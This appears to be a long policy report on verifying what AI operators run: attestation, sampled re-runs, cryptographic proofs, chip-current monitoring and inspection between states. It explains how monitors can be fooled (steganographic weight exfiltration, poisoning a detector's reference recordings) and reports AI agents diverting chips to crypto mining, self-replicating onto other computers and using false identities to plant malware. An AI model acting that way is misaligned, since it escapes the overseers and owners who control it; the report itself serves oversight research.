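An operator can give much better evidence than an outsider can collect through a customer account, because it has the weights, the logs and the machines. It may also have a reason to cooperate, such as a demand for proof from a regulator or large customer, or a worry that an intruder has tampered with its servers. But the operator controls most of this evidence, and a log it could have edited is little more reliable than its word. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that an operator can't easily falsify: signed statements from the hardware, re-runs of past requests, mathematical proofs, and measurements of the electric current the chips draw.

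### Attestation from a trusted execution environment

Even a machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter what runs inside a trusted execution environment, such as the one Tinfoil uses for Duck.ai's open-weight models. Attestation lets someone elsewhere check what that is:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes the information that others need to check its signatures.
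2. When the environment starts, the hardware measures the software by computing its hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the file. The software can then hash the model's weights in the same way.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the hashes together with that number. This stops the operator from reusing an old statement.
4. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's published key and compares the hashes with those of the software and model it expects.
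5. If everything matches, the customer encrypts the prompt so that only this environment can read it.

A valid signature shows that a genuine chip loaded particular files. Someone still has to read the software's source code, confirm that it produces the program with the signed hash, and publish a reference hash for the weights. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest comparing the hashes of the weights and code from training, safety testing and deployment. This would show whether customers were getting the model that the evaluators had tested.

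Attestation shows nothing about the operator's other machines. The Canadian company in the earlier example could attest one server in Japan and send half of its customers' questions to another that runs a cheaper model. Customers could prevent this only if their software required a valid signature before every connection. The signature also doesn't show who owns the operator or who is asking the questions.

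The method fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key, because they could then sign false statements about any machine. An operator has its chips in its own building, so it can take them apart. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, similarly judges that this technology already allows some checks but probably cannot keep secrets from every government.

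None of the four large AI services that Ansari examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) offered attestation to customers who use their models, according to documentation from May 2026. Google and Amazon do rent out isolated environments for customers' own software, and Nvidia supports them on its H100 and B200 chips. Ansari therefore attributes the lack of attestation to the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology.

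### Re-running a sample of requests

Another way to check an operator's account is to repeat some of the computation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes such a check for a company that fears an intruder has taken over its inference servers to steal the model's weights. The intruder can send data out only in the model's answers. Where two words would both sound natural, the intruder's software could use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect the bits.

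The check works as follows:

1. A separate computer logs each prompt and answer, the versions of the model and software, and the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices.
2. A verification server picks logged requests at random and keeps its choices secret.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each prompt and answer, and calculates which token the seed should have produced at each position.
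4. It scores the differences, and the security team investigates if they exceed a set limit.

The trusted copy reads the logged text in a single pass instead of writing the answer again. This takes less computing because chips are typically three to five times less efficient when they write one token at a time. Re-running 1% of requests should therefore add less than 1% to the operator's computing bill.

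Suppose that the operator re-runs 1% of answers and that a re-run always exposes an altered one. Each altered answer has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of catching at least one of 300 is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

With a fixed sampling rate, this result depends on the number of altered answers, not the total traffic. A single altered answer would escape detection 99% of the time. If re-runs recognise only half of the altered answers they check, the chance of catching at least one of the 300 drops to about 78%.

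An inspector can also check a fixed number of answers instead of a fixed percentage. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of answers contain hidden data, checking 460 answers at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. That number is enough whether the service has given a hundred thousand answers or a billion.

Stealing a large model takes far more than 300 answers. An intruder who filled every 2-kilobyte answer with stolen data would need 500 million answers to copy out a one-terabyte model. The sample would certainly include some of these altered answers, so the intruder has to make the alterations look like the differences that occur between unaltered runs.

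### Why identical requests give different results

Honest runs differ because computers round numbers, which can make the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 a second time still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

An AI chip splits each calculation into many parts and adds up the results. The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. Batch size changes with demand, so the same question can produce slightly different numbers at different times. The model usually still outputs the same token, but sometimes two candidates are so close that rounding differences change which one it outputs.

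The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. In one common method of choosing a token, the software lays the candidates along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and uses the seed to pick a point on the line. Suppose "big" covers 0 to 0.600, "large" covers 0.600 to 0.850, and the point is 0.605. The software chooses "large". On another chip, rounding might move the boundary to 0.606, and the software would choose "big".

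To allow for this, the verifier replaces the point with a narrow bell curve around it. If the curve has a standard deviation of 0.01, about 69% of it lies over "large", 31% over "big" and almost none over words at the far end of the line. The verifier would accept either of the first two words and flag a word from the far end. Rinberg and colleagues set the cut-off by scoring ordinary traffic and choosing a level that only a small share of honestly generated tokens would fail.

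They tested four open-weight models with about 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 real chat prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. The software in these tests chose tokens by a different method, so they used an equivalent score. About 0.1% of honest tokens from the largest model got the most suspicious score possible, so they also checked whether each token was among the model's most likely candidates.

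On the largest model, the combined check limited an intruder to less than 0.5% of the information that the answers could otherwise carry, so stealing the model would take at least 200 times as long. If a one-terabyte model sent out a terabyte of text a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. This estimate is cautious because it assumes the intruder could exploit every choice that the verifier would accept.

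The false-alarm rate is less clear, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. The method scores each token separately, so a rate of 1% would produce about five false flags in a 500-token answer, while 0.01% would produce one false flag in every twenty such answers. The lower rate would be much easier for a security team to work with, although the team could also wait for several flags before investigating.

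The same scores can reveal a compressed model. Rinberg and colleagues report that Karvonen and others, in related work, distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Black-box tests of endpoints often need far more text because the tester doesn't have the seed.

These results depend on the log, which Rinberg and colleagues assume is complete and unaltered. They also assume that the intruder can't choose the seed or predict the sample. They suggest storing hashes of the records on several independent systems, so that later changes would be visible. That is reasonable for a company protecting itself from an intruder, but a company under investigation by a regulator could leave requests out of the log from the start. The regulator would need another record of the traffic to compare with the log.

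### Can the tolerance be removed?

Any tolerance for rounding differences leaves room for hidden data. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that a verifier who knows the original conditions can reproduce the rounding exactly and therefore needs no tolerance.

Cankaya ran several models on rented Nvidia chips with two widely used open-source programs. The results were identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format, the batch size and the way the work was divided among chips stayed the same. Two chips of the same type from different rental companies also gave identical results. The content of other users' requests in the same batch did not affect the result; only the number of requests did.

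The exception was some older code for compressed models, in which parts of the chip add to the same total in an order that changes from run to run. One model's results varied with this code but were stable with a newer alternative.

Most of the necessary conditions stay fixed while a service is running, so the operator would mainly have to record the batch size, which is one extra whole number for each step of the calculation. The operator could instead use software that always adds numbers in the same order, but Cankaya cites an earlier version that reduced output by about 20%.

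The verifier may not need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, and used it to reproduce a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. If the check requires an exact match, a false claim about the chip or software would usually cause a mismatch. A large AI company's private serving software would be a harder test, since it may split a much bigger model among many chips and use shortcuts such as having a small model draft the answer.

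### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof would let an outsider check that an answer came from a particular model without re-running it or seeing its weights. The operator first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and computes a proof that these weights, applied to a given prompt, produced the answer. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prompt can stay secret too.

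The obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues put it at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models on the scale of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 series. At 100 seconds per token, proving a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours, and at 1,000 seconds it would take nearly six days. Cankaya wrote in June 2026 that performance had improved significantly, but did not give a new time per token.

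Sampling could reduce the computation required. If an inspector asked for proofs of 460 randomly chosen tokens, the operator could produce them in a little over five days at 1,000 seconds each. This would be far too slow for serving customers but might be tolerable for an annual inspection. The proofs would cover only answers the operator had disclosed, and the inspector would still need evidence that the committed weights belonged to the advertised model.

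### Measuring the electric current

An inspector can measure what the chips do instead of checking answers. Compute providers can already do this roughly from power use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a much finer measurement on a single Nvidia H200 chip, to try to detect training when the operator had declared only inference and idle time.

A coil clamped around the chip's power cable measured the current about 200,000 times a second, and Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The prohibited work was training, either openly or with one of five disguises:

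- switching back and forth between training and inference;
- training at the same time as inference, using the chip's spare capacity;
- varying the timing of the training steps;
- padding the training with other work;
- lowering the chip's power limit.

Earlier detectors learned from examples of training and could fail on an unfamiliar disguise. Kimpson reports that one by Rahman and Tajdari was 98% accurate overall but detected only 43% of training under one disguise it had not learned. Kimpson's detector learned only what declared work looks like and flagged anything else. It divided the recordings into five-second windows and took 25 measurements of each, such as how the current fluctuated. Kimpson set the threshold for flagging a window so that 5% of windows from separate recordings of declared work would exceed it.

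The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under all five disguises. Kimpson then ran it continuously on recordings from another day, set to raise an alarm whenever three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. The recordings contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden by alternating it with inference, some only about five seconds long. The detector found all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

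The false-alarm figure is weaker than it looks, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was serving answers, but it served them for only 28 minutes, so Kimpson calculates that the true rate during serving could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even the idle rate, about one alarm in eight hours, would produce some 1,200 alarms an hour across 10,000 chips, unless inspectors combined or filtered them.

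#### How an operator could corrupt the reference

The detector's accuracy depends on its reference recordings of declared work, which are used to train it and set its threshold. If these recordings include no idle time, the detector raises an alarm when a chip is idle. In the experiment, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which an inspector would notice immediately.

Other mistakes produce no warning. In one test, the detector learned only from recordings of the chip generating answers, but Kimpson included idle time when setting the threshold. Idle time looked so unfamiliar to the detector that the threshold rose high enough to accept training too. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

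An operator could cause the same failure deliberately. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, and the monitor then detected none of the best-hidden training. Inspectors could test the monitor by running some training themselves, but an undisguised test would probably have missed this failure, because the monitor would still have flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. They would have to hide their test training as well as the training they were worried about, or make sure that nobody could train during the reference recordings.

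#### The limits of the laboratory setting

The experiment used one chip and one model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. The declared work was also unusually simple, whereas a commercial operator may serve many models under changing demand, and the reference would have to include all of them. Kimpson didn't test an operator that adjusted its disguise after studying the detector, or the disguise that had defeated earlier detectors most often. The best-hidden training scored only slightly above the threshold, so a better disguise might well succeed.

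An alarm also doesn't prove that training took place. Ordinary scientific computing set off the monitor's alarm almost continuously because the operator hadn't declared it. The experiment did not test whether monitoring the current could detect an operator swapping one chatbot for another.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can show | Effect on customers' data | Cost | Whom one must trust |
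|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which software and weights a particular machine loaded | Prompts can stay hidden from the operator | Suitable chips and changes to the service | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the software |
| Re-running a sample | Whether logged answers fit the declared model | Someone must store the text, and the verification server must process it | Less than 1% extra computing for a 1% sample, plus storage | Whoever keeps the log, chooses the sample and runs the trusted copy |
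| Cryptographic proof | Whether committed weights produced a particular answer | The verifier needn't see the prompt | Hundreds to thousands of seconds per token in 2025 | The designers of the proof system and whoever identified the weights |
| Current measurement | Whether a chip's activity resembles declared work | No text leaves the machine, though the current reveals something about the activity | Probes, recorders and staff to investigate alarms | Whoever installed the probe and supervised the reference recordings |

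Re-running a sample is the most practical of these methods today for a regulator who wants to know which model a company is serving. It needs no new chips and costs little. Its main drawback is privacy, because it conflicts with zero-retention agreements and with services such as Tinfoil's.

Some designs combine methods to reduce this conflict. In *EigenAI* (2026), a proposal from a blockchain project, the operator runs each model on a single type of chip so that results are repeatable. It also publishes an encrypted record of each request with a signed receipt, and puts down a deposit. If someone challenges an answer, verifiers re-run the request inside trusted execution environments. The text stays encrypted unless there is a dispute, and then it is meant to be readable only inside those environments.

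*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a check that repeats only part of the model's computation. The operator records hashes of the intermediate results as a request passes through the model, and the customer recomputes a selected block of layers inside a trusted execution environment. If the operator substituted an entirely different model, checking any block should reveal it, but a change to one block might escape a check of another. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that if a check relies only on intermediate results, a dishonest operator could write any text it liked, run that text through the genuine model afterwards, and record the correct numbers.

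### Inspection between states

Suppose the US and China agreed to limit what their AI data centres may do. Each would want to check the other without revealing its own models or its users' prompts. They would struggle to agree on attestation, because China would have to trust signatures from American-designed chips, and the US would have to trust that Chinese engineers hadn't extracted the keys. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They call this "a tall order". The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar option, in which the parties jointly build and guard neutral data centres.

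The inspectors would also need a log that the host country couldn't falsify. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to create one at the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world:

1. All traffic passes through a gateway, which rewrites the technical labels on each message and evens out the timing, since either could carry a hidden signal. Where it needs random numbers, the two countries generate them jointly.
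2. The gateway computes a hash of the contents of each message and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
3. A passive splitter on the optical fibre gives the host country a copy of everything that leaves for the inspectors, so it can confirm that they receive nothing else.
4. The host country stores the original messages.
5. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The host must send the matching messages to a secure facility, which re-runs the work without showing the text to the inspectors.

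The host can't invent a more innocent message afterwards, because its hash wouldn't match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting it. As with the 460 checks in the earlier example, the number of challenges needed doesn't grow with the traffic.

The storage needed grows with the traffic. Chat services often send each token separately, with about 200 bytes of packaging. Roughly 760 H100s might produce 33 million 1,000-token answers a day, and storing those answers alone in this form would take about 6.6 terabytes a day. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

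The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving through the cables, but it can't stop the work itself. Inspectors would have to make sure there was no other connection and that nobody carried data out on a disk. Current sensors might detect training whose results never leave the building. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation. Neither system would find a data centre that the host had never declared.

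People remain important for checking an operator's account. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up whistleblower protection and interviews with AI staff within a year, while most of the technical methods need years of development. Expert estimates for building verification into AI hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

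### Why inference is harder to monitor than training

Random checks suit rules that an operator has to break thousands of times to gain anything, such as a ban on serving an unapproved model. Inspectors also have many chances to notice a training run that lasts for weeks or months, and catching any part of it may be enough. Random checks are much weaker against a single harmful answer, because one answer can contain the complete instructions for a weapon, and a random check of 1% of answers would miss it 99% of the time.

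Because chips constantly exchange data during training, inspectors could also restrict training by limiting that exchange. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips and limiting the connections between groups. Each group could still run a model to answer questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. A similar limit couldn't block prohibited inference while allowing permitted inference, because both send out ordinary text.

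According to Scher and Thiergart, monitoring how a model is used requires inspectors to know about every running copy and to apply the agreed oversight to each one. Re-running logged requests could help with the second task by confirming, for example, that the operator had used an agreed filter for dangerous content. Finding every copy is harder because running a model takes fewer chips than training it. Scher and Thiergart think governments might be able, with great difficulty, to control all the hardware suitable for running a model that needs more than about 64 advanced chips. They consider this infeasible for a model that runs on consumer machines.

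They think the most promising option is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres, secure enough to stop theft by insiders, including the host government's own agents. They also discuss encrypting the weights so that only approved chips could use them, or performing a small but essential part of every calculation at a central site. Encryption would again depend on chips that a state couldn't break into, and the central site would help only if nobody could reproduce its part of the calculation elsewhere.

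## Which models and operators escape tracking?

Guarding a model's weights in a few monitored data centres doesn't help once the developer has published them. This approach also depends on outsiders being able to see what happens in the data centres, which is difficult when the developer owns them. An operator can also avoid attention by running a model at many small sites instead of one large one. Of these three gaps, good figures exist only for published weights.

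### Open-weight models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

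Other estimates are similar. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* puts AISI's overall estimate from December 2025 at about four to eight months. Mondaq reports that CAISI, the US testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in July.

A lag of this size limits what a recall can achieve. Fable 5 was released in June. If the lag holds, people will be able to download models with similar hacking abilities sometime between October 2026 and January 2027.

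Use is harder to measure than ability. Mondaq reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter. It also reports that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and that about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, were built on Qwen. The OpenRouter figure covers only one reseller and counts Chinese models, of which the leading ones are mostly open-weight. It doesn't measure untracked use, because all of those tokens went through companies that could have kept records. Downloads are also a poor measure, since one copy may sit unused while another serves a million people, and nobody can count the requests that people send to models on their own machines.

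The hardware needed depends mainly on memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights:

memory for the weights = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which gives these minimum numbers of chips:

| Number of weights | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB, 1 chip | 13.5 GB, 1 chip |
| 405 billion | 810 GB, 11 chips | about 203 GB, 3 chips |
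| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB, 25 chips | 500 GB, 7 chips |

A working service needs more memory than this to hold the conversations in progress, and 4-bit compression usually reduces quality somewhat. Still, the smallest model in the table, once compressed, fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes, and one eight-chip server can hold the largest. Scher and Thiergart think governments might, with great difficulty, control all the suitable hardware for models that need more than 64 chips, but the trillion-weight model needs far fewer, even uncompressed.

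A person can therefore run a small model at home without leaving a record anywhere else. Someone who wants to run a large model will more often rent a server. The compute provider then has a name and a payment record for the customer, but it normally can't see which model is running.

Safeguards are also much weaker on a downloaded model. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate filter, and that the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it doesn't host.

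### Developers' own data centres and internal use

A developer that owns its data centres has no outside compute provider to check it, and a model used only by the developer's staff has no customers to identify. Heim and colleagues would treat such a developer as its own compute provider, but it would be reporting on itself. A register that lists models only when the public gets access would omit internal models. Ansari cites legal research concluding that the EU AI Act applies to models used only internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what this means for inference.

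Outsiders can only estimate the size of this gap, because the companies hold the records. It is probably most serious just before a release, when a developer's staff may be using a model more capable than anything on sale.

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes ROME, an AI agent (a model that can use software tools and carry out tasks by itself) at a laboratory linked to Alibaba. Without being told to, ROME diverted chips meant for its own training to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the researchers' servers. The cloud company was monitoring the network for its own protection, and outsiders know about the incident because the researchers published it. A more secretive company might not have detected the incident or disclosed it.

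Scher and Thiergart describe a check that doesn't need an independent provider, which they call "compute accounting". The developer keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the developer then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. The remainder has to be very small. A developer with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Suppose that it can account for 80 million of them, or 91%. At 40% of peak speed, the other 7.6 million could perform:

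7.6 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

That would be enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. If the developer instead used those hours to answer questions with a finished model, it could produce about 14 trillion tokens, at the 500 tokens per second per chip implied by the earlier example of 760 H100s.

The method also assumes that inspectors know about all the chips. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips on site and install cameras, or they could verify roughly where future chips are by timing how quickly the chips respond to servers in known places. Inspectors could start counting immediately if governments let them in, but verifying locations remotely would probably require chips that are harder to tamper with.

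### Small sites and decentralised networks

Decentralised networks such as Petals and Bittensor spread inference over computers that belong to many people. They can split a single request among machines in several countries, so no one government has authority over all the owners.

A model split this way runs slowly. If it is spread over ten computers and passing data from one to the next takes a twentieth of a second, each token takes half a second to go through all ten, and a 1,000-token answer takes more than eight minutes. Ansari expects the problem to ease as more developers use "mixture of experts" designs, in which each token needs only some of the weights and less data has to travel. Ansari doesn't estimate how much inference these networks carry today. The delays suggest that they suit patient users better than a busy commercial service.

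An operator can avoid the delay by putting a complete copy of the model at each site. Under the US rule on offshore rentals, 760 H100s reach the limit, which is enough chips to fill 95 eight-chip servers. If each server held a whole model, together they could still produce about 33 million answers a day. But if the operator rented each server from a different, unconnected provider, each provider would see only a customer renting one server. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres because groups of, for example, 5,000 chips could combine for a large training run. To find inference spread across single servers, inspectors would have to look at sites hundreds of times smaller.

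Members of a decentralised network have to be able to find one another, so investigators can look for the network too. They have no comparable way to find a model on a single disconnected computer. Ansari concludes that the only control left in that case is over the hardware.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to assess which controls work against whom. Ansari began with 27 candidates and kept the 20 that were distinct from one another and supported by both academic work and companies' documentation.

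Ansari rated each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale: in production, near-term (two to three years away), needing research (five to ten years), or speculative. Ansari then rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine four roles (the developer, the operator, the user and someone who fine-tunes the model) with three levels of resources, the highest being a state's. The table counts the adversaries against which each mechanism is adequate, partly effective or inadequate. Where the counts add up to less than twelve, the mechanism doesn't apply to the remaining adversaries.

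| Mechanism | Function | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each request | Monitoring | In production | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Classifying requests by the parts of the model they activate | Monitoring | Near-term | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Counting reasoning tokens and reused text separately | Monitoring | In production | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Logging the region that served a request | Monitoring | In production | 2 | 2 | 2 |
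| Identifying accounts and tracing requests | Monitoring | In production | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Measuring power and cost per request | Monitoring | Speculative | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Attestation | Verification | Near-term | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | Verification | Needs research | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Verification | Needs research | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Signing agents' tool calls | Verification | In production | 5 | 4 | 0 |
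| Reporting results of capability tests | Verification | In production | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Logging retrieved documents and citations | Verification | In production | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Inspecting the model's written reasoning | Verification | In production | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Licensing and access control | Enforcement | In production | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Filtering answers | Enforcement | In production | 2 | 5 | 5 |
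| Restricting where inference takes place | Enforcement | In production | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rate limits | Enforcement | In production | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Rules on what agents may do | Enforcement | In production | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Isolating the tools that agents use | Enforcement | In production | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Off-switch | Enforcement | In production | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Fifteen of the twenty have a commercial basis in production. The number that Ansari considers adequate falls quickly as the adversary gains resources:

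| Adversary | Low resources | Medium resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Operator | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Seventeen mechanisms are inadequate against a state-level operator, mostly because such an operator can run the model on its own machines, where nobody else's meters, filters or account rules apply. The other three are partly effective. Signed tool calls and attestation rely on cryptographic keys that are hard to forge, though a state might steal them. Ansari's case for rate limits is weaker because it assumes that an operator has to go through a commercial platform to reach many customers, and an intelligence service running a model for its own analysts doesn't need customers.

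In 45 of 60 ratings for developers, the mechanism doesn't apply at all. Most of these mechanisms were built to manage customers, so they help little with internal use.

People who fine-tune a model can train it to stop refusing requests, which defeats any control that depends on the model's own behaviour. A separate filter or an account suspension can still work, but only if a different company runs the platform, which is not the case when someone runs downloaded weights at home.

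The ratings are mainly one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step less ready. The usual measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.74, but another way of calculating it gives 0.53. With only seven items, changing a single rating moves the higher figure by about 0.13. Nobody else checked the ratings of how well the mechanisms withstand adversaries, which most of the argument depends on. Ansari also searched the four companies' documentation for keywords instead of reading it in full.

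A mechanism can be "in production" without working as regulation. Companies count tokens for billing, but a regulator would need some assurance that they report the full count honestly. Reports of capability tests get a high score because they could reveal that someone has altered a model. That score is probably too generous, because Ansari concedes that a company writes its own reports and could test one model while serving another.

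### AI agents as customers and operators

All of these schemes depend on there being a person or company behind each account. Egan and Heim suggested that checking customers' legal identity could stop a rogue AI system from renting chips. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations, tests some of the abilities such a system would need. Models did well at using cloud companies' websites and renting suitable servers but failed the identity check completely. This supports Egan and Heim's idea, although AISI expected models to do substantially better on the identity check as image generation improved.

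On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These combined figures don't show how much of the improvement came from identity checks. AISI saw the progress only in controlled, simplified environments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI considered success in the real world unlikely for now and had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

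The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes tests by Palisade Research, a security laboratory, in which agents tried to break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there. Their success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. The computers were poorly defended and the researchers had told the agents which ones to attack, so the rate would be much lower against well-protected machines. Agents based on closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead. One agent left copies in four countries. An agent that takes over someone else's computer does not go through a cloud company's identity check.

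Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that an agent in a British government test used false identities to plant malware. This doesn't prove that the agent could have deceived a bank or a cloud company. ROME was already running on servers that its developers were entitled to use, so it didn't need a false identity, and a check on the account holder would have found nothing wrong.

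One proposed remedy is to give each agent an identifier tied to a responsible person or company. An issuer would check their identity and sign a digital credential stating what the agent may do, such as spend up to $500 a month on servers. A cloud company would verify the signature before renting to the agent and would know whom to hold responsible if something went wrong.

Ansari found that Anthropic and Google sign some records of a model's reasoning or tool use so that their own systems can detect tampering, but outsiders can't yet use those signatures to prove where an action came from. Ansari left out a related idea, verifying the chain of instructions when one agent delegates work to another, because it had only one academic source and no product.

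Agent identifiers would work best for honest companies that want to know whose agent placed an order. Someone running an open-weight agent could leave the identifier off. A cloud company would then have to refuse agents without one, but an agent filling in a web form can look much like a person, so the company would probably have to check everyone.

### Is partial coverage worth having?

People who favour tracking despite these gaps argue that the most capable models appear first on large clusters belonging to a few companies, so watching those companies gives others time to prepare. AISI similarly argues that strong safeguards on the leading models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but attackers can't yet get it cheaply. Based on AISI's July figures, the buffer for hacking would be about four to seven months.

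Large clusters also matter after training, because those with the most chips benefit most from having a finished model attempt a problem many times. Cloud platforms are well placed to supervise that kind of use. Ansari compared four settings for governing inference (national regulation, international agreements, industry self-regulation and cloud marketplaces) and found that marketplaces could use ten of the twenty mechanisms as a main instrument of control, more than any other setting.

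The opposing argument is that this advantage keeps shrinking. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three a year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need about 10^25 in two years, so a fixed threshold would miss an equally capable successor. Developers can also deliberately stay under a threshold, for example by reusing parts of existing models, or by training less and using more compute for inference. All ten of the marketplaces' instruments stop working once a model runs on the customer's own hardware.

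There is less evidence that tracking drives people to unwatched services. Some ChatGPT users talked about switching to local models when they saw identity checks, but that doesn't show that they switched. The popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter may simply reflect their lower prices. Mondaq also lists among their attractions that they can't be switched off from the US, and the June shutdown gave foreign customers a good reason to care about this. But that shutdown was a recall, and a company might fear another recall while welcoming routine record-keeping.

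Much of the disagreement is about how much computing a harmful use requires. At the rate in the 760-chip example, one eight-chip server could produce about 350,000 answers a day. That is far more than a criminal gang needs, but not nearly enough to serve a country or run the huge numbers of agents that a large company or an army might want, so tracking big clusters would still cover those larger uses.

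The buffer's value also depends on what defenders can do with it. In half a year, they can find and repair many software flaws, which was the purpose of giving Mythos to selected partners first. The buffer is much less useful against biological weapons, because governments can't develop and distribute new vaccines as quickly as software companies issue patches.

The buffer could disappear if a company that publishes its weights took the lead. According to Mondaq, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, which topped a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Judged by that leaderboard, the buffer would have been eleven days. But one leaderboard is weak evidence, and CAISI's broader tests put other leading Chinese models months behind.
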